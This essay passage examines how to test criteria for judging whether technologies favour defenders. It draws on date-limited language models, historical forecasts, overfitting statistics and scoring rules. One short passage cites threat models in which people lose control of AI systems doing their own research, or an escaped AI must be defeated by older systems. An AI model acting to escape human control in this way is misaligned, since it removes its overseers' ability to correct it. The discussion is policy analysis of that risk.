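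Researchers have therefore begun to train models on old text alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on English text from before 1931. Few such models fit the decision dates in this test:

- For penicillin in 1945, the nearest is Ranke-4B, a family of models from Göttlich and colleagues whose latest cutoff is 1946.
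- For spy satellites in 1960, there is a family with cutoffs up to 1963 that learned from American newspapers. Its models have only 110 million parameters, far too few to reason about a treaty or a camera.
- For the internet in 1995, *NoLBERT* (2025) used text from 1976 to 1995 only. This also keeps out older meanings of words, such as "running a program" in the sense of organising an event. But the model is meant for representing texts in statistical studies, so it can't write an argued answer.
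- For public-key cryptography in 1976, there seems to be nothing suitable.

*DatedGPT* (2026) has twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, which could be useful for testing newer technologies.

The old-text models are also weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built their own model, TypewriterLM, and asked several such models about events since 1700. The best, talkie, gave correct information and the right year for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 6.2% for TypewriterLM. A coder with a source pack doesn't need to remember much, but it needs to understand what it reads. On a set of difficult school science questions, the basic version of talkie scored 35.6% and TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, where guessing would score about 25%.

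Part of this weakness comes from modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The shortage of clean old text is probably a bigger cause. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports date-limited models that come within a few percentage points of leading open models, so a cutoff need not make a model much less capable. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which might be able to code passably.

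The other difficulty is leakage, where later information gets into a model that is supposed to lack it. In one exchange, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. It also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Leaks can come from modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or from files with wrong dates. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own model's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals in a library collection. The catalogue dated each journal by the year the series began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 got through the filter.

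Measured leakage is small. Even on a generous definition, none of the models that Luo and colleagues tested gave correct information about more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But this method can detect leaks only in models that can recall events. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 leaked nothing, but it also could not identify and date any event from before its cutoff. Information about famous technologies may leak more than information about the average event, because modern editors are likely to mention them. For penicillin, a single stray article about hospital infections in the 1950s could give a model the answer to the question on scaling.

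Asking a model about the future won't reliably reveal what it has learned about later events. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Yet the model had learned details about the end of that war.

Statistical checks for memorisation also have problems. A common one is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treat a sudden drop as evidence that the model had memorised the earlier outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that a model also has a legitimate advantage just before its cutoff, because its training data includes recent news about the subject. The check can't separate this advantage from leakage. Another check is to infer that a model has memorised a text if it predicts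 the words unusually well. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) considers data from after the cutoff a stronger control than this check.

Even a model with no knowledge of later events could get a hint about outcomes from the choice of cases. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) warns that backtests give information away if they favour events that occurred. Someone asked in 1945 to classify penicillin and no other new drug might guess that penicillin would matter. Including drugs that never became important would hide this clue.

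Training a model to hold a conversation can also reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this affected its behaviour. After this kind of training, an earlier version answered in lists. A modern judge could also reward worries about antibiotic resistance that few people had in 1945. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by taking their training answers from old documents, though they still used a modern model to write questions and select examples.

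For now, the best use of these models may be to measure hindsight. Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", which has the same design as talkie but was trained on text from the modern web. An assessor could give both models the same source pack and compare their answers, much as Fischhoff compared students who knew the ending with students who didn't. The comparison would be imperfect because the models differ in much more than their knowledge of outcomes.

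### What forecasters got right and wrong

One can keep hindsight out of the answers by studying judgements that people wrote down at the time. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the American government paid for several "retrospective technology assessments", which examined the effects of old technologies in the hope of learning to assess new ones. One covered the Atlantic telegraph cable. Another led to Tarr, McCurley and colleagues' *Water and Wastes* (1984), about American wastewater from 1800 to 1932. Tarr and colleagues looked for the key decision points and for secondary effects on society as well as the intended ones. Secondary effects matter a lot for sewers, since a sewer that empties into a river protects the town that built it but can harm the next town downstream.

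This is useful history, but it tests foresight only if it also records what people expected. Ithiel de Sola Pool came closer with his study of the telephone. He asked who had foreseen its effects on society, what methods they had used, and whether the same methods could work for newer technologies. This approach can mislead because some forecasters succeed by luck. If 64 people each predict six events by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right, and a historian who finds that person's letters may be very impressed by the method. To judge a method properly, the historian also has to collect the failures of everyone who used it.

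Wise's study of American forecasts from 1890 to 1940 included failures as well as successes. He found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself, and that specific expertise was unrelated to accuracy. This mildly supports blind coding, because coders who have never worked on a technology may do as well as specialists. He also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. So assessors can't expect to avoid errors by answering "no shift" whenever the evidence is confusing, even though Tabarrok may be right that the balance between attack and defence rarely moves.

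*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* attributes the success of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about computers and communication to long trends that were already visible, as equipment kept getting more capable and cheaper. This suggests that forecasts deserve more trust when they rest on such trends. Trends should help most with the scaling question. In 1976 a cryptographer could project that both sides would have faster computers, and could calculate that longer keys would favour the defender. Trends help less with asymmetric use. An official in 1960 could have projected that satellite cameras would improve, but not whether a president would use the pictures to sign a treaty or to plan an attack.

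### Why effects are hard to foresee

Early forecasts tend to focus on a technology's most direct uses. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives the example of electricity. Its most direct use as a weapon would have been to electrocute enemy soldiers, but it changed war much more through radio, radar and computers. GPS, the satellite navigation system, is another example. In 1977 Congress's auditors criticised the programme because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Soldiers' portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Now GPS is in nearly every American military vehicle and missile, and commanders worry about relying on it too much.

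A forecast also gets weaker with each extra step between a device and its effect. When Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible, he needed the gun to make attacks very costly, generals to understand this, and governments to avoid war as a result. Even if each step had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, all three would happen only about 22% of the time. In the First World War, machine guns did make attacks across open ground terribly costly. Maxim was therefore roughly right about the cost of attack and wrong about war. The question about direct action would have exposed the weakness, because the gun could prevent a war only by frightening people into making peace. (Maxim was also selling guns, and *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* notes that people who develop a technology tend to play down its drawbacks.)

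Other forecasts fail because they leave out the opponent's response. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, each able to strike a different target. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, called this the last frontier of America's nuclear advantage, and that officials expected to keep their lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles, which could carry more warheads.

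This was dangerous for both countries. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos. With three, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve, which gives each country a reason to fire first in a crisis.

Here the published criteria seem better than the judgement of the time. To answer the question on asymmetric use, an American official would have had to consider what happens if everybody has the device, and so imagine Soviet missiles with several warheads too. Officials could have worked this out in 1970 without any later evidence. They might not have accepted the answer, because they had strong reasons to want the weapon.

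At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, governments agreed to identify especially offensive weapons, so that they could restrict those and let each country keep its defences. Committees of experts tried to list them but couldn't agree. Britain and the United States, which had many battleships, regarded submarines as offensive. Countries with small navies replied that weak countries used submarines to defend themselves against battleships.

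The delegates were partly serving their own interests, but they were also thinking of different harms. A submarine can help stop an invasion fleet, but it can also starve an island by sinking the ships that bring its food. An assessor who had to name the harm and the parties first would give different answers for invasion and blockade, which is clearer than a single list of offensive weapons. This approach probably wouldn't have saved the conference, since Britain, which depended on imported food, would have insisted on discussing blockade.

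Ufimtsev's censors had to judge something even less definite than a submarine. In 1962 they let him publish equations for how radar waves scatter from the edges of simple shapes, and an American translation followed in 1971. The censors must have seen plenty of other theoretical physics that looked equally harmless. Calling their decision a blunder would be judging it in hindsight, as the Oregon newspaper did when it blamed the warden once Bowles had gone. The essay *Hindsight bias* makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. To prevent the accident, engineers would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals. Likewise, a policy strict enough to stop Ufimtsev's work would also have stopped a lot of useful physics.

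The five questions wouldn't have helped the censors much. A set of equations doesn't act on any particular harm, so the rule can't settle whether to approve the manuscript, and somebody still has to decide. The censors might have done better to ask what else an enemy would need before the work became useful. Part of the answer was computers fast enough to apply the equations to the shape of an aircraft. Faster computers were among the easiest things to forecast in the 1960s, but it takes hindsight to know that computers were the thing to watch.

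## How much a score on a few chosen technologies can show

Even if an assessor could forget how each technology turned out, four would be a small sample, and these four are all famous. The table lists the verdicts beside the outcomes.

| Technology | Verdict | Direct harm | Attacker-defender cost | Whole-system risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1976: defensive. 1996: no verdict, or defensive without the forced abstention | No shift at 10 years, better at 45 | No shift at 10 years; at 45, better against eavesdroppers | No shift at 10 years, cannot tell at 45 |
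| Internet | 1983 and 1995: no verdict | Cannot tell | Worse at 10 and 40 years | Cannot tell |
| Antibiotics | 1945: defensive | Better at 10 and 80 years | Better at 10 years, cannot tell at 80 | Better at 10 and 80 years |
| Spy satellites | 1960: no verdict | Cannot tell | No shift at 12 years; by 2026, worse for countries that hide missiles on land | Better at 12 years, cannot tell by 2026 |
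| Commercial satellite images | 1994: no verdict | Cannot tell | No shift at 10 years; at 32, better against surprise invasion, worse for distant bases | No shift at 10 years, cannot tell at 32 |

At the earliest decision dates, the rule classified only two of the four technologies, cryptography and antibiotics, and it classified both as "defensive". Both classifications look right on direct harm in the long run, though anyone grading the one for cryptography in 1986 would have marked it wrong because so little had changed. On cost, the classification of cryptography is right where eavesdroppers are concerned, but the classification of antibiotics still can't be graded after 80 years. On whole-system risk, only the classification of antibiotics has a clear grade.

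The long-run score is two out of two or one out of one, depending on the standard. A generous grader could raise it to four out of four by counting the abstentions on the internet and satellites as correct, since both technologies had mixed effects, but even that score would prove less than it seems to.

### What a perfect score leaves possible

Suppose a rule would classify a share p of all relevant technologies correctly. If the cases are independent, it gets n of them right in a row with probability pⁿ. By a common convention, one rules out a value of p only if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. (This is one-sided 95% confidence.) The lowest value that survives is the nth root of 0.05:

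| Cases, all classified correctly | Lowest true accuracy still compatible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A perfect score on four cases therefore doesn't rule out guessing, since coin flips would get all four right one time in 16. A single mistake weakens the result a lot, because three right out of four is compatible with a true accuracy of only 25%. To rule out a true accuracy below 90%, an assessor would need 29 straight successes, which would require dated evidence and an agreed outcome for each of 29 unrelated technologies.

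These limits don't show what is likely, and few people would guess that carefully argued criteria do worse than a coin toss. It is more useful to ask how much four successes should sway someone who is undecided. A sound rule might be right 80% of the time and a useless one 50%. The sound rule would get all four cases right with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the useless one with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Four successes therefore favour the sound rule by 6.6 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up 87% confident that the rule was sound.

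That calculation assumes an assessor who doesn't know the outcomes, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people who do know them can't reliably set them aside. Suppose knowing the outcomes corrects half of each rule's mistakes, because an assessor heading for the wrong answer looks for more evidence and reconsiders. The sound rule now scores 90% and the useless one 75%. Four successes then favour the sound rule by only (0.9/0.75)⁴, or 2.1 to 1, and the undecided person ends up 67% confident. It would take about ten successes with hindsight to match four without it. For the two verdicts the rule actually gave, the ratio is 2.6 to 1 without hindsight and 1.4 to 1 with it.

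Hindsight weakens the evidence from failures less than the evidence from successes. Without hindsight, the sound rule fails 20% of the time and the useless one 50%, so a failure is 2.5 times as likely to come from the useless rule as from the sound one, if both are tested equally often. With hindsight, the rates fall to 10% and 25%, and the ratio is still 2.5. It stays the same only because hindsight corrects the same share of both rules' mistakes in this example, and nobody has measured whether it does so in practice. The general point still seems right, because a rule that gives the wrong answer even when the person applying it knows the right one probably has a real fault.

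### Criteria that fit by luck

Suppose that ten people each invent a criterion that is no better than a coin flip. Each criterion has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four cases. The chance that none of them does is (15/16)¹⁰, or 52%, so there is a 48% chance that at least one has a perfect record. If only the inventor of that criterion publishes, readers won't know about the other nine.

Investors have a lot of experience with this problem, known as overfitting, because they test trading strategies on old prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) shows how quickly it appears when strategies are judged by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by how much the returns vary. If a researcher tests ten strategies on one year of prices, and each has a true ratio of zero, the highest ratio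 measured will be 1.57 on average.

More data helps only slowly, because the expected ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years. With four years of prices, the best of the ten worthless strategies would still have an expected ratio of about 0.79. A researcher can try about 45 independent worthless strategies on five years of data, but only seven on two years, before the best of them has an expected ratio of 1.

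In one of their examples, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random, with no monthly pattern, and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. The versions differed in the day of entry, the holding period, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version was to enter the market on the 11th business day of the month and hold for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a statistical test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero.

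Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 trading algorithms that people had written and backtested (run on past market data) on Quantopian, an online platform. An algorithm's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in how well it did afterwards. The more often its author had backtested it, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

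Bailey and colleagues compare hiding the failed attempts to an old fraud. A man writes to 1,600 investors, telling half that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month he writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, splitting them the same way. After four months, 100 people have seen him make four correct forecasts in a row, and some may give him their savings. To protect themselves, they would need to know how many letters he sent.

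The same applies to criteria for technology. The verdict rule used here involves at least four choices that could have gone the other way:

- whether an "unclear" answer on scaling is good enough
- whether the answer on distribution affects the verdict
- whether a device can act "directly" if somebody has to respond to it
- whether unpredictability forces an abstention.

Four yes-or-no choices give 16 possible rules. If each rule's verdicts were set by independent coin flips, the chance that at least one rule matched all four cases would be 64%. The real chance is lower because the rules share most of their questions and are far from independent. Some of the choices matter a great deal. Requiring a "yes" on distribution would leave only cryptography with a verdict, and so would requiring one on scaling. Loosening the definition of direct action would change nothing, because satellites would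 still fail on asymmetric use.

Choosing how to define a technology also adds versions of the test. "Antibiotics as a group" was rated "defensive", but "penicillin alone" got no verdict, and the internet almost passed when the assessor considered only whether it could survive physical damage. Anyone who runs a larger test should therefore publish every version they tried, including the ones they dropped. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting without knowing how many versions were tried.

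Some other lessons from finance are harder to apply to the history of technology. A trader with thousands of daily prices can design a strategy on half of them and test it on the rest, but four technologies are too few to split this way. Bailey and colleagues also acknowledge that holding data back is unconvincing when the researcher has already seen all of it. Anyone testing a criterion on penicillin already knows how penicillin turned out. They show, too, that an overfitted strategy can lose money, rather than just earn nothing, if prices tend to fall back after a rise. The history of technology has no obvious equivalent to this effect, so an overfitted criterion is more likely to be useless than to consistently favour the wrong technologies.

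### Why famous technologies are easy to get right

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months G. K. Gilbert had pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

Finley did have some skill. There were 51 tornadoes, and he forecast 28 of them, at the price of 72 false alarms. The philosopher Charles Peirce suggested a score that gives him credit for this. It takes the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracts the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one:

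28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.52

Someone who always says "no tornado" gets zero, and so does someone who always says "tornado".

The equivalent for technology is a rule that labels every technology "defensive". On direct harm, this rule would have made no clear mistake on any of the four technologies, because none of them scored "worse". It would also never have abstained, so by that standard it beats the five questions, which is absurd. Its failure shows only on the cost standard, mainly because of the internet. One can't calculate Peirce's score for direct harm, since that requires at least one technology that made the harm worse.

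Peirce's score isn't the only reasonable one. Finley scored 0.22 on Gilbert's own measure and 0.14 on one by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle. Doolittle also doubted that any single number could adequately score predictions when there are three or more possible events. The outcomes here can be "better", "worse", "no shift" or "cannot tell", which is a good reason to publish the whole table instead of a percentage.

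People who choose familiar technologies will tend to pick ones that society has accepted, because failed inventions are mostly forgotten and governments restrict some dangerous technologies. But on a random sample, a criterion that labels every technology "no shift" might score well, if *The Offense Defense Balance Rarely Changes* is right.

Famous cases also tend to be clear-cut. Medical researchers make a similar mistake when they try a new test only on people who are obviously ill or obviously healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated a test's performance about threefold, compared with studies that recruited people without first sorting the sick from the well. There is no reason to expect the same figure for technologies, but a rule that can tell penicillin from nerve gas may not help with a new messaging app, which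 funders are more likely to need advice about.

Selection can work in the other direction too. The European Environment Agency publishes *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series of reports on hazards and how governments handled them. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in most of the series' cases, somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted. A reader who saw only these cases would conclude that governments should act on every warning. The agency acknowledged this gap in its 2001 volume and looked for false alarms in the next one.

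Researchers collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms and decided that only four were. Irish Environment names them as American swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The low count seems to vindicate caution, but Cox (2007) disputed it in *Regulatory False Positives*. He praised the idea of checking the precautionary principle against history but argued that the researchers had used questionable criteria to count many highly uncertain risks as real. If just ten of those cases were false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 14. The 88 cases also came from complaints about regulation, so they can't show how often caution goes wrong in general.

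Much the same thing has happened to the theory that war is more likely when attacking is easy. Van Evera's three cases supported it, Lieber's four technologies went against it, and Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* found the support from three and a half centuries of European wars "decidedly mixed". These scholars partly disagree about definitions, but anyone who had read only Van Evera's cases or only Lieber's would have been much too confident about whether the theory was right.

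### A fairer list of cases

A better test would draw technologies at random from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every project in a government's research budget for 1950. The sample would then include technologies that failed, which would show that none of the five questions covers whether a technology will work. For example, a parachute that seldom opens could pass all five if its design looked convincing on paper.

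The list should also include technologies that did serious damage. *Late lessons* covers several, including lead in petrol, mercury and the insecticide DDT. DDT would be a good case because it looked much like penicillin in 1945. It killed the insects that spread malaria and typhus, it seemed to do people little harm, and nobody knew how long it would keep working. An assessor would probably have called it defensive for the same reasons as penicillin. It saved many lives, but it also harmed wildlife, and insects became resistant to it.

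Abandoned technologies are harder to use as test cases. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by the research group AI Impacts, covers technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but did not. It includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which the group values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody held back because of harm to others. Other candidates include human genetic engineering.

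The project's cases are useful raw material, but they were included because of worry about the technology, so a rule that condemned every technology would score well on them. Nobody can observe the effects of a technology that was never used, so such cases can show whether the criteria agree with the people who held back, but not whether those people were right. Technologies that some countries used and others gave up would be more informative.

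If harmful technologies are rare, a random draw of 30 might include only two or three. The organiser can draw more of them, but a rule's accuracy then depends on the proportion of harmful technologies in the sample. Suppose a list contains 900 protective technologies and 100 harmful ones, and a moderately good rule classifies 90% of the protective ones as defensive, but also 60% of the harmful ones.

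| | Accuracy on the full list | Accuracy on 50 protective and 50 harmful | Peirce's score on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately good rule | 85% | 65% | 0.3 |
| Always "defensive" | 90% | 50% | 0 |

The rubber stamp scores higher than the other rule on the full list and lower on the balanced sample, although neither rule has changed. Each rule's Peirce score is the same on both, so it is a better guide here. A funder still has to consider separately how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

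Adding more technologies helps less if they are closely related. After penicillin, an assessor could add streptomycin and eight other antibiotics and report ten successes. But bacteria can become resistant to all of them, doctors use them in similar ways, and anyone who judged one correctly would probably judge the others correctly too. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that n related ones are worth:

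n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the cases' results, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If r is 0.8 for the ten antibiotics, they provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent cases.

The four technologies in this test overlap as well. Browsers brought public-key cryptography to the public over the internet, and criminals use both technologies for ransomware. If the average correlation between the four is as low as 0.3, they are worth about two independent cases. For the same reason, judging cryptography in both 1976 and 1996 doesn't provide two independent cases.

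### What one hard case can do

So far this section has treated each technology as one entry in a tally. Many case-study researchers think this is the wrong way to use cases. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that a single well-chosen case can often support a generalisation. Karl Popper's example of falsification was the claim that all swans are white, which a single black swan refutes. Flyvbjerg thinks close study is good at finding such counterexamples, because cases that seem to fit a claim from a distance often turn out not to.

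Flyvbjerg recommends looking for critical cases. For example, a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains studied one workplace that followed every safety rule, rather than a representative sample. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful firms probably had it too. Flyvbjerg calls a case "most likely" if a claim should hold there if it holds anywhere. Finding that the claim fails in such a case is strong evidence against it, while finding that it holds shows little.

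Antibiotics are close to a most likely case for the whole verdict rule, so their passing is only weak evidence for it. Public-key cryptography in 1976 is a most likely case for the narrower claim that people can foresee a technology's effects if it has a narrow purpose and those effects follow from its defining features. It met both conditions, yet ransomware took twenty years to appear in print. That one case is evidence against a confident "yes" on predictability, and several easy successes wouldn't outweigh it.

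One objection is that a single counterexample refutes a universal claim but not a tendency, and writers on differential development mostly claim tendencies. Sandberg, for instance, expects risks to be more predictable, though not perfectly so, when they come from a technology's defining features. Ransomware is a problem for anyone who treats a "yes" on a criterion as a guarantee, but it is only mild evidence against Sandberg's claim.

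The other objection is that an apparent counterexample may not be one. *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, a research note on Flyvbjerg's article, accepts that all findings are fallible and depend on the theory behind them. For example, someone could argue that ransomware really resulted from untraceable payments, and that the 1976 answer was correct.

Even choosing a critical case is difficult. Flyvbjerg picked the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there, so if powerful interests could override it in Aalborg, they could probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through his research, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually strong, which made Aalborg an extreme case rather than a critical one. Someone who chose penicillin as a typical medicine could make a similar mistake.

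Flyvbjerg goes further, arguing that predictive theory does not, and probably cannot, exist in the study of human affairs. If so, no list of questions will classify technologies reliably, and funders should develop their judgement by studying cases, as doctors and chess players do. This seems too pessimistic about effects that depend mostly on engineering, such as the benefit of longer encryption keys, but it is more convincing about how presidents will use photographs.

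He also points out that one closely studied case can test many expectations. He quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who once dismissed single-case studies as almost worthless but later changed his mind. Campbell noticed that a theory about one community also implies dozens of other things about it, and that a careful researcher often finds that no available theory fits them all. Similarly, calling penicillin defensive implies something about how it works, who can get it, how bacteria will respond and whether the protection will last. The classification was right about most of these, and the mistake is easier to see by checking each implication than by looking at the final score.

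The antibiotics case suggests adding a question to the original five about whether a defence becomes less effective with use. The satellite case suggests another, about whether the answer would change if somebody built a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Both questions look like improvements, and finding them didn't require an estimate of the rule's accuracy. But a rule that includes the first question will handle antibiotics well because somebody wrote the question with antibiotics in mind, so showing that the rule works requires testing it on a new case, such as DDT.

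## Whether old cases resemble new ones, and tests that run forward

Testing the rule on DDT would show whether it works on a technology that the rule's designer didn't have in mind, but DDT is still a twentieth-century technology. Funders mostly need advice about technologies that are new or don't exist yet. A rule could be right about every old technology and still fail on these if they differ in a relevant way.

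### Harms that allow no second attempt

Buterin's case for optimism is partly historical. His 2023 essay described a pattern in which one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it. One reader objected that people had lived with his examples, such as smog and acid rain, for years before dealing with them. A superintelligent AI might do so much damage the first time that nobody could build the next version.

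The defences in this test mostly came after the harm too. Doctors had watched patients die of infected wounds for centuries before penicillin, and programmers fixed the flaws behind the Morris worm only after it had spread. In each case people could fail, look at what had gone wrong and try again.

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies the same worry to AI systems that carry out AI research without human help. People can't go back to a safer arrangement if they lose control of such systems. They also can't rehearse the later stages at full scale, because the rehearsal might cause the disaster.

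For harms like this, a good average record isn't enough. If a rule has a 90% chance of classifying each technology correctly, and the cases are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of classifying ten without a mistake. Those odds are acceptable when a mistake wastes a grant, but not when any mistake could be fatal. Backtests provide little evidence about fatal mistakes, because people can run them only in a world that has not yet made one. The nearest cases here concern nuclear war, and their score for direct harm was "cannot tell".

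Some critics also think that the new technologies will favour attackers more than the old ones did. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI often favours attackers, partly because of "patch lag", the delay before people install a software fix. Power grid operators may be unable to shut the grid down for an update, or the company that wrote the software may have gone out of business. Old flaws can then stay open for years, while AI makes them easier for novices to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about Buterin's programme because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

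### What carries over from old cases

One reply is that the mechanisms recur even if the outcomes don't. Patch lag, for example, already slowed the response to the Morris worm in 1988. Anyone who had studied that case would ask how long people will take to install a new defence. Likewise, Garfinkel and Dafoe's question about walls, whether defenders could cover every point of attack, applies to attacks with drones or pathogens.

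Sandberg gives an example from AI. He thinks people could easily foresee that large language models would enable new scams and disinformation, because the models extend what earlier language software could do. This is the same kind of reasoning as projecting longer keys and faster computers in 1976.

Even the worry about having only one attempt depends partly on how AI capability scales with computing power, which nobody can determine by studying antibiotics. Another reader of Buterin's essay suggested that extra computing power might bring diminishing returns. People who held most of the computers and weapons could then use older, more reliable AI systems to defeat a newer one that had escaped. If returns don't diminish, the older systems would be little help.

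The reply seems right about which questions to ask, since past cases can teach an assessor to ask about patch lag, resistance or who else will own the device. It seems much weaker about the answers, because only evidence from a new field can show how strong each effect will be there.

### When people act on the ranking

Nobody in 1945 funded penicillin on the grounds that it counted as defensive under this rule, so that classification couldn't affect the outcome. But a ranking that funders use is meant to affect outcomes. If a government announces that a new lock is defensive and subsidises it, manufacturers may improve the lock, which helps the prediction come true. Burglars may also buy the lock to practise on, which could make the prediction fail.

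A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm. In a current example, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that resists quantum computers.

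Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two firms had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The firms did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said they would now replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 rather than in several years' time. If everyone else does the same, attackers may find little left to exploit, and people in 2032 may decide that the warning was exaggerated.

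Because a forecast can influence events, it is better to record two, such as the chance of a major data theft if most large organisations replace their encryption by 2029 and the chance if they don't. Keeping a single forecast secret would also avoid influencing events, but it would help nobody. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the two futures will happen. Comparing organisations that replaced their encryption early with those that did so late would provide some evidence about the other forecast, though the early movers are probably more careful in other ways too.

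### Recording a forecast and scoring it

A forward test means recording a ranking before anyone knows the outcome and scoring it later. This removes hindsight and forces the forecaster to be definite. The record needs at least a verdict, a probability, a horizon (the date for scoring it) and a standard for judging the outcome.

Here is an invented entry for ML-KEM, an American standard that lets strangers agree on a key and was designed to resist quantum computers:

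| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technology | ML-KEM-512, the version with the smallest keys |
| Verdict | Defensive |
| Harm | An eavesdropper reads messages between strangers |
| Outcome standard | Attacker-defender cost |
| Claim to score | The best published attack still takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ operations on any kind of computer |
| Probability | 0.8 |
| Horizon | End of 2031 |
| Judge | A panel of cryptographers, named at the start |

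The Brier score is a common way to grade such a forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better:

- If the claim comes true, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it turns out false, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80% and says so expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100%, she expects 0.2, because she expects to score 1 one time in five. If she says 60%, she also expects 0.2.

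A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score 0.64 on one in five of their 80% forecasts. Someone who always says 50% will always score 0.25. Over many forecasts, someone who always says 80% will beat that only if more than 65% of the claims come true.

Finley's problem with tornadoes also applies here. If nine technologies in ten cause no shift between attack and defence, a person who knows nothing about any of them can average a score of 0.09 by giving each a 10% chance of causing one. A ranking has to beat that score as well as the coin-flipper's.

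The main drawback of forward tests is how long they take. Public-key cryptography scored "no shift" after ten years, and a funder can't wait until 2036 to find out whether to trust the criteria. Forecasters can add claims with shorter horizons, such as how many organisations will have adopted a defence in two years, but adoption is only a step towards protection. A forward test also can't show what would have happened if the technology had arrived later, so that comparison remains as uncertain as it was for penicillin.

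### Quantum-resistant encryption in 2026

Sandberg calls the development of quantum-resistant encryption "one clear example" of differential development. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. People foresaw this threat long before anyone could build such a computer, so they had time to design replacements.

Many of the replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with many dimensions. Certain problems about these grids seem hard even for quantum computers. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, started with a very orderly lattice and disguised it. A forger would have to recognise the original lattice under the disguise.

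In May 2026, NIST, the agency that sets American encryption standards, advanced the digital signature scheme HAWK to the third round of its selection process (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. The model worked with one researcher who was not an expert on lattices, and the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

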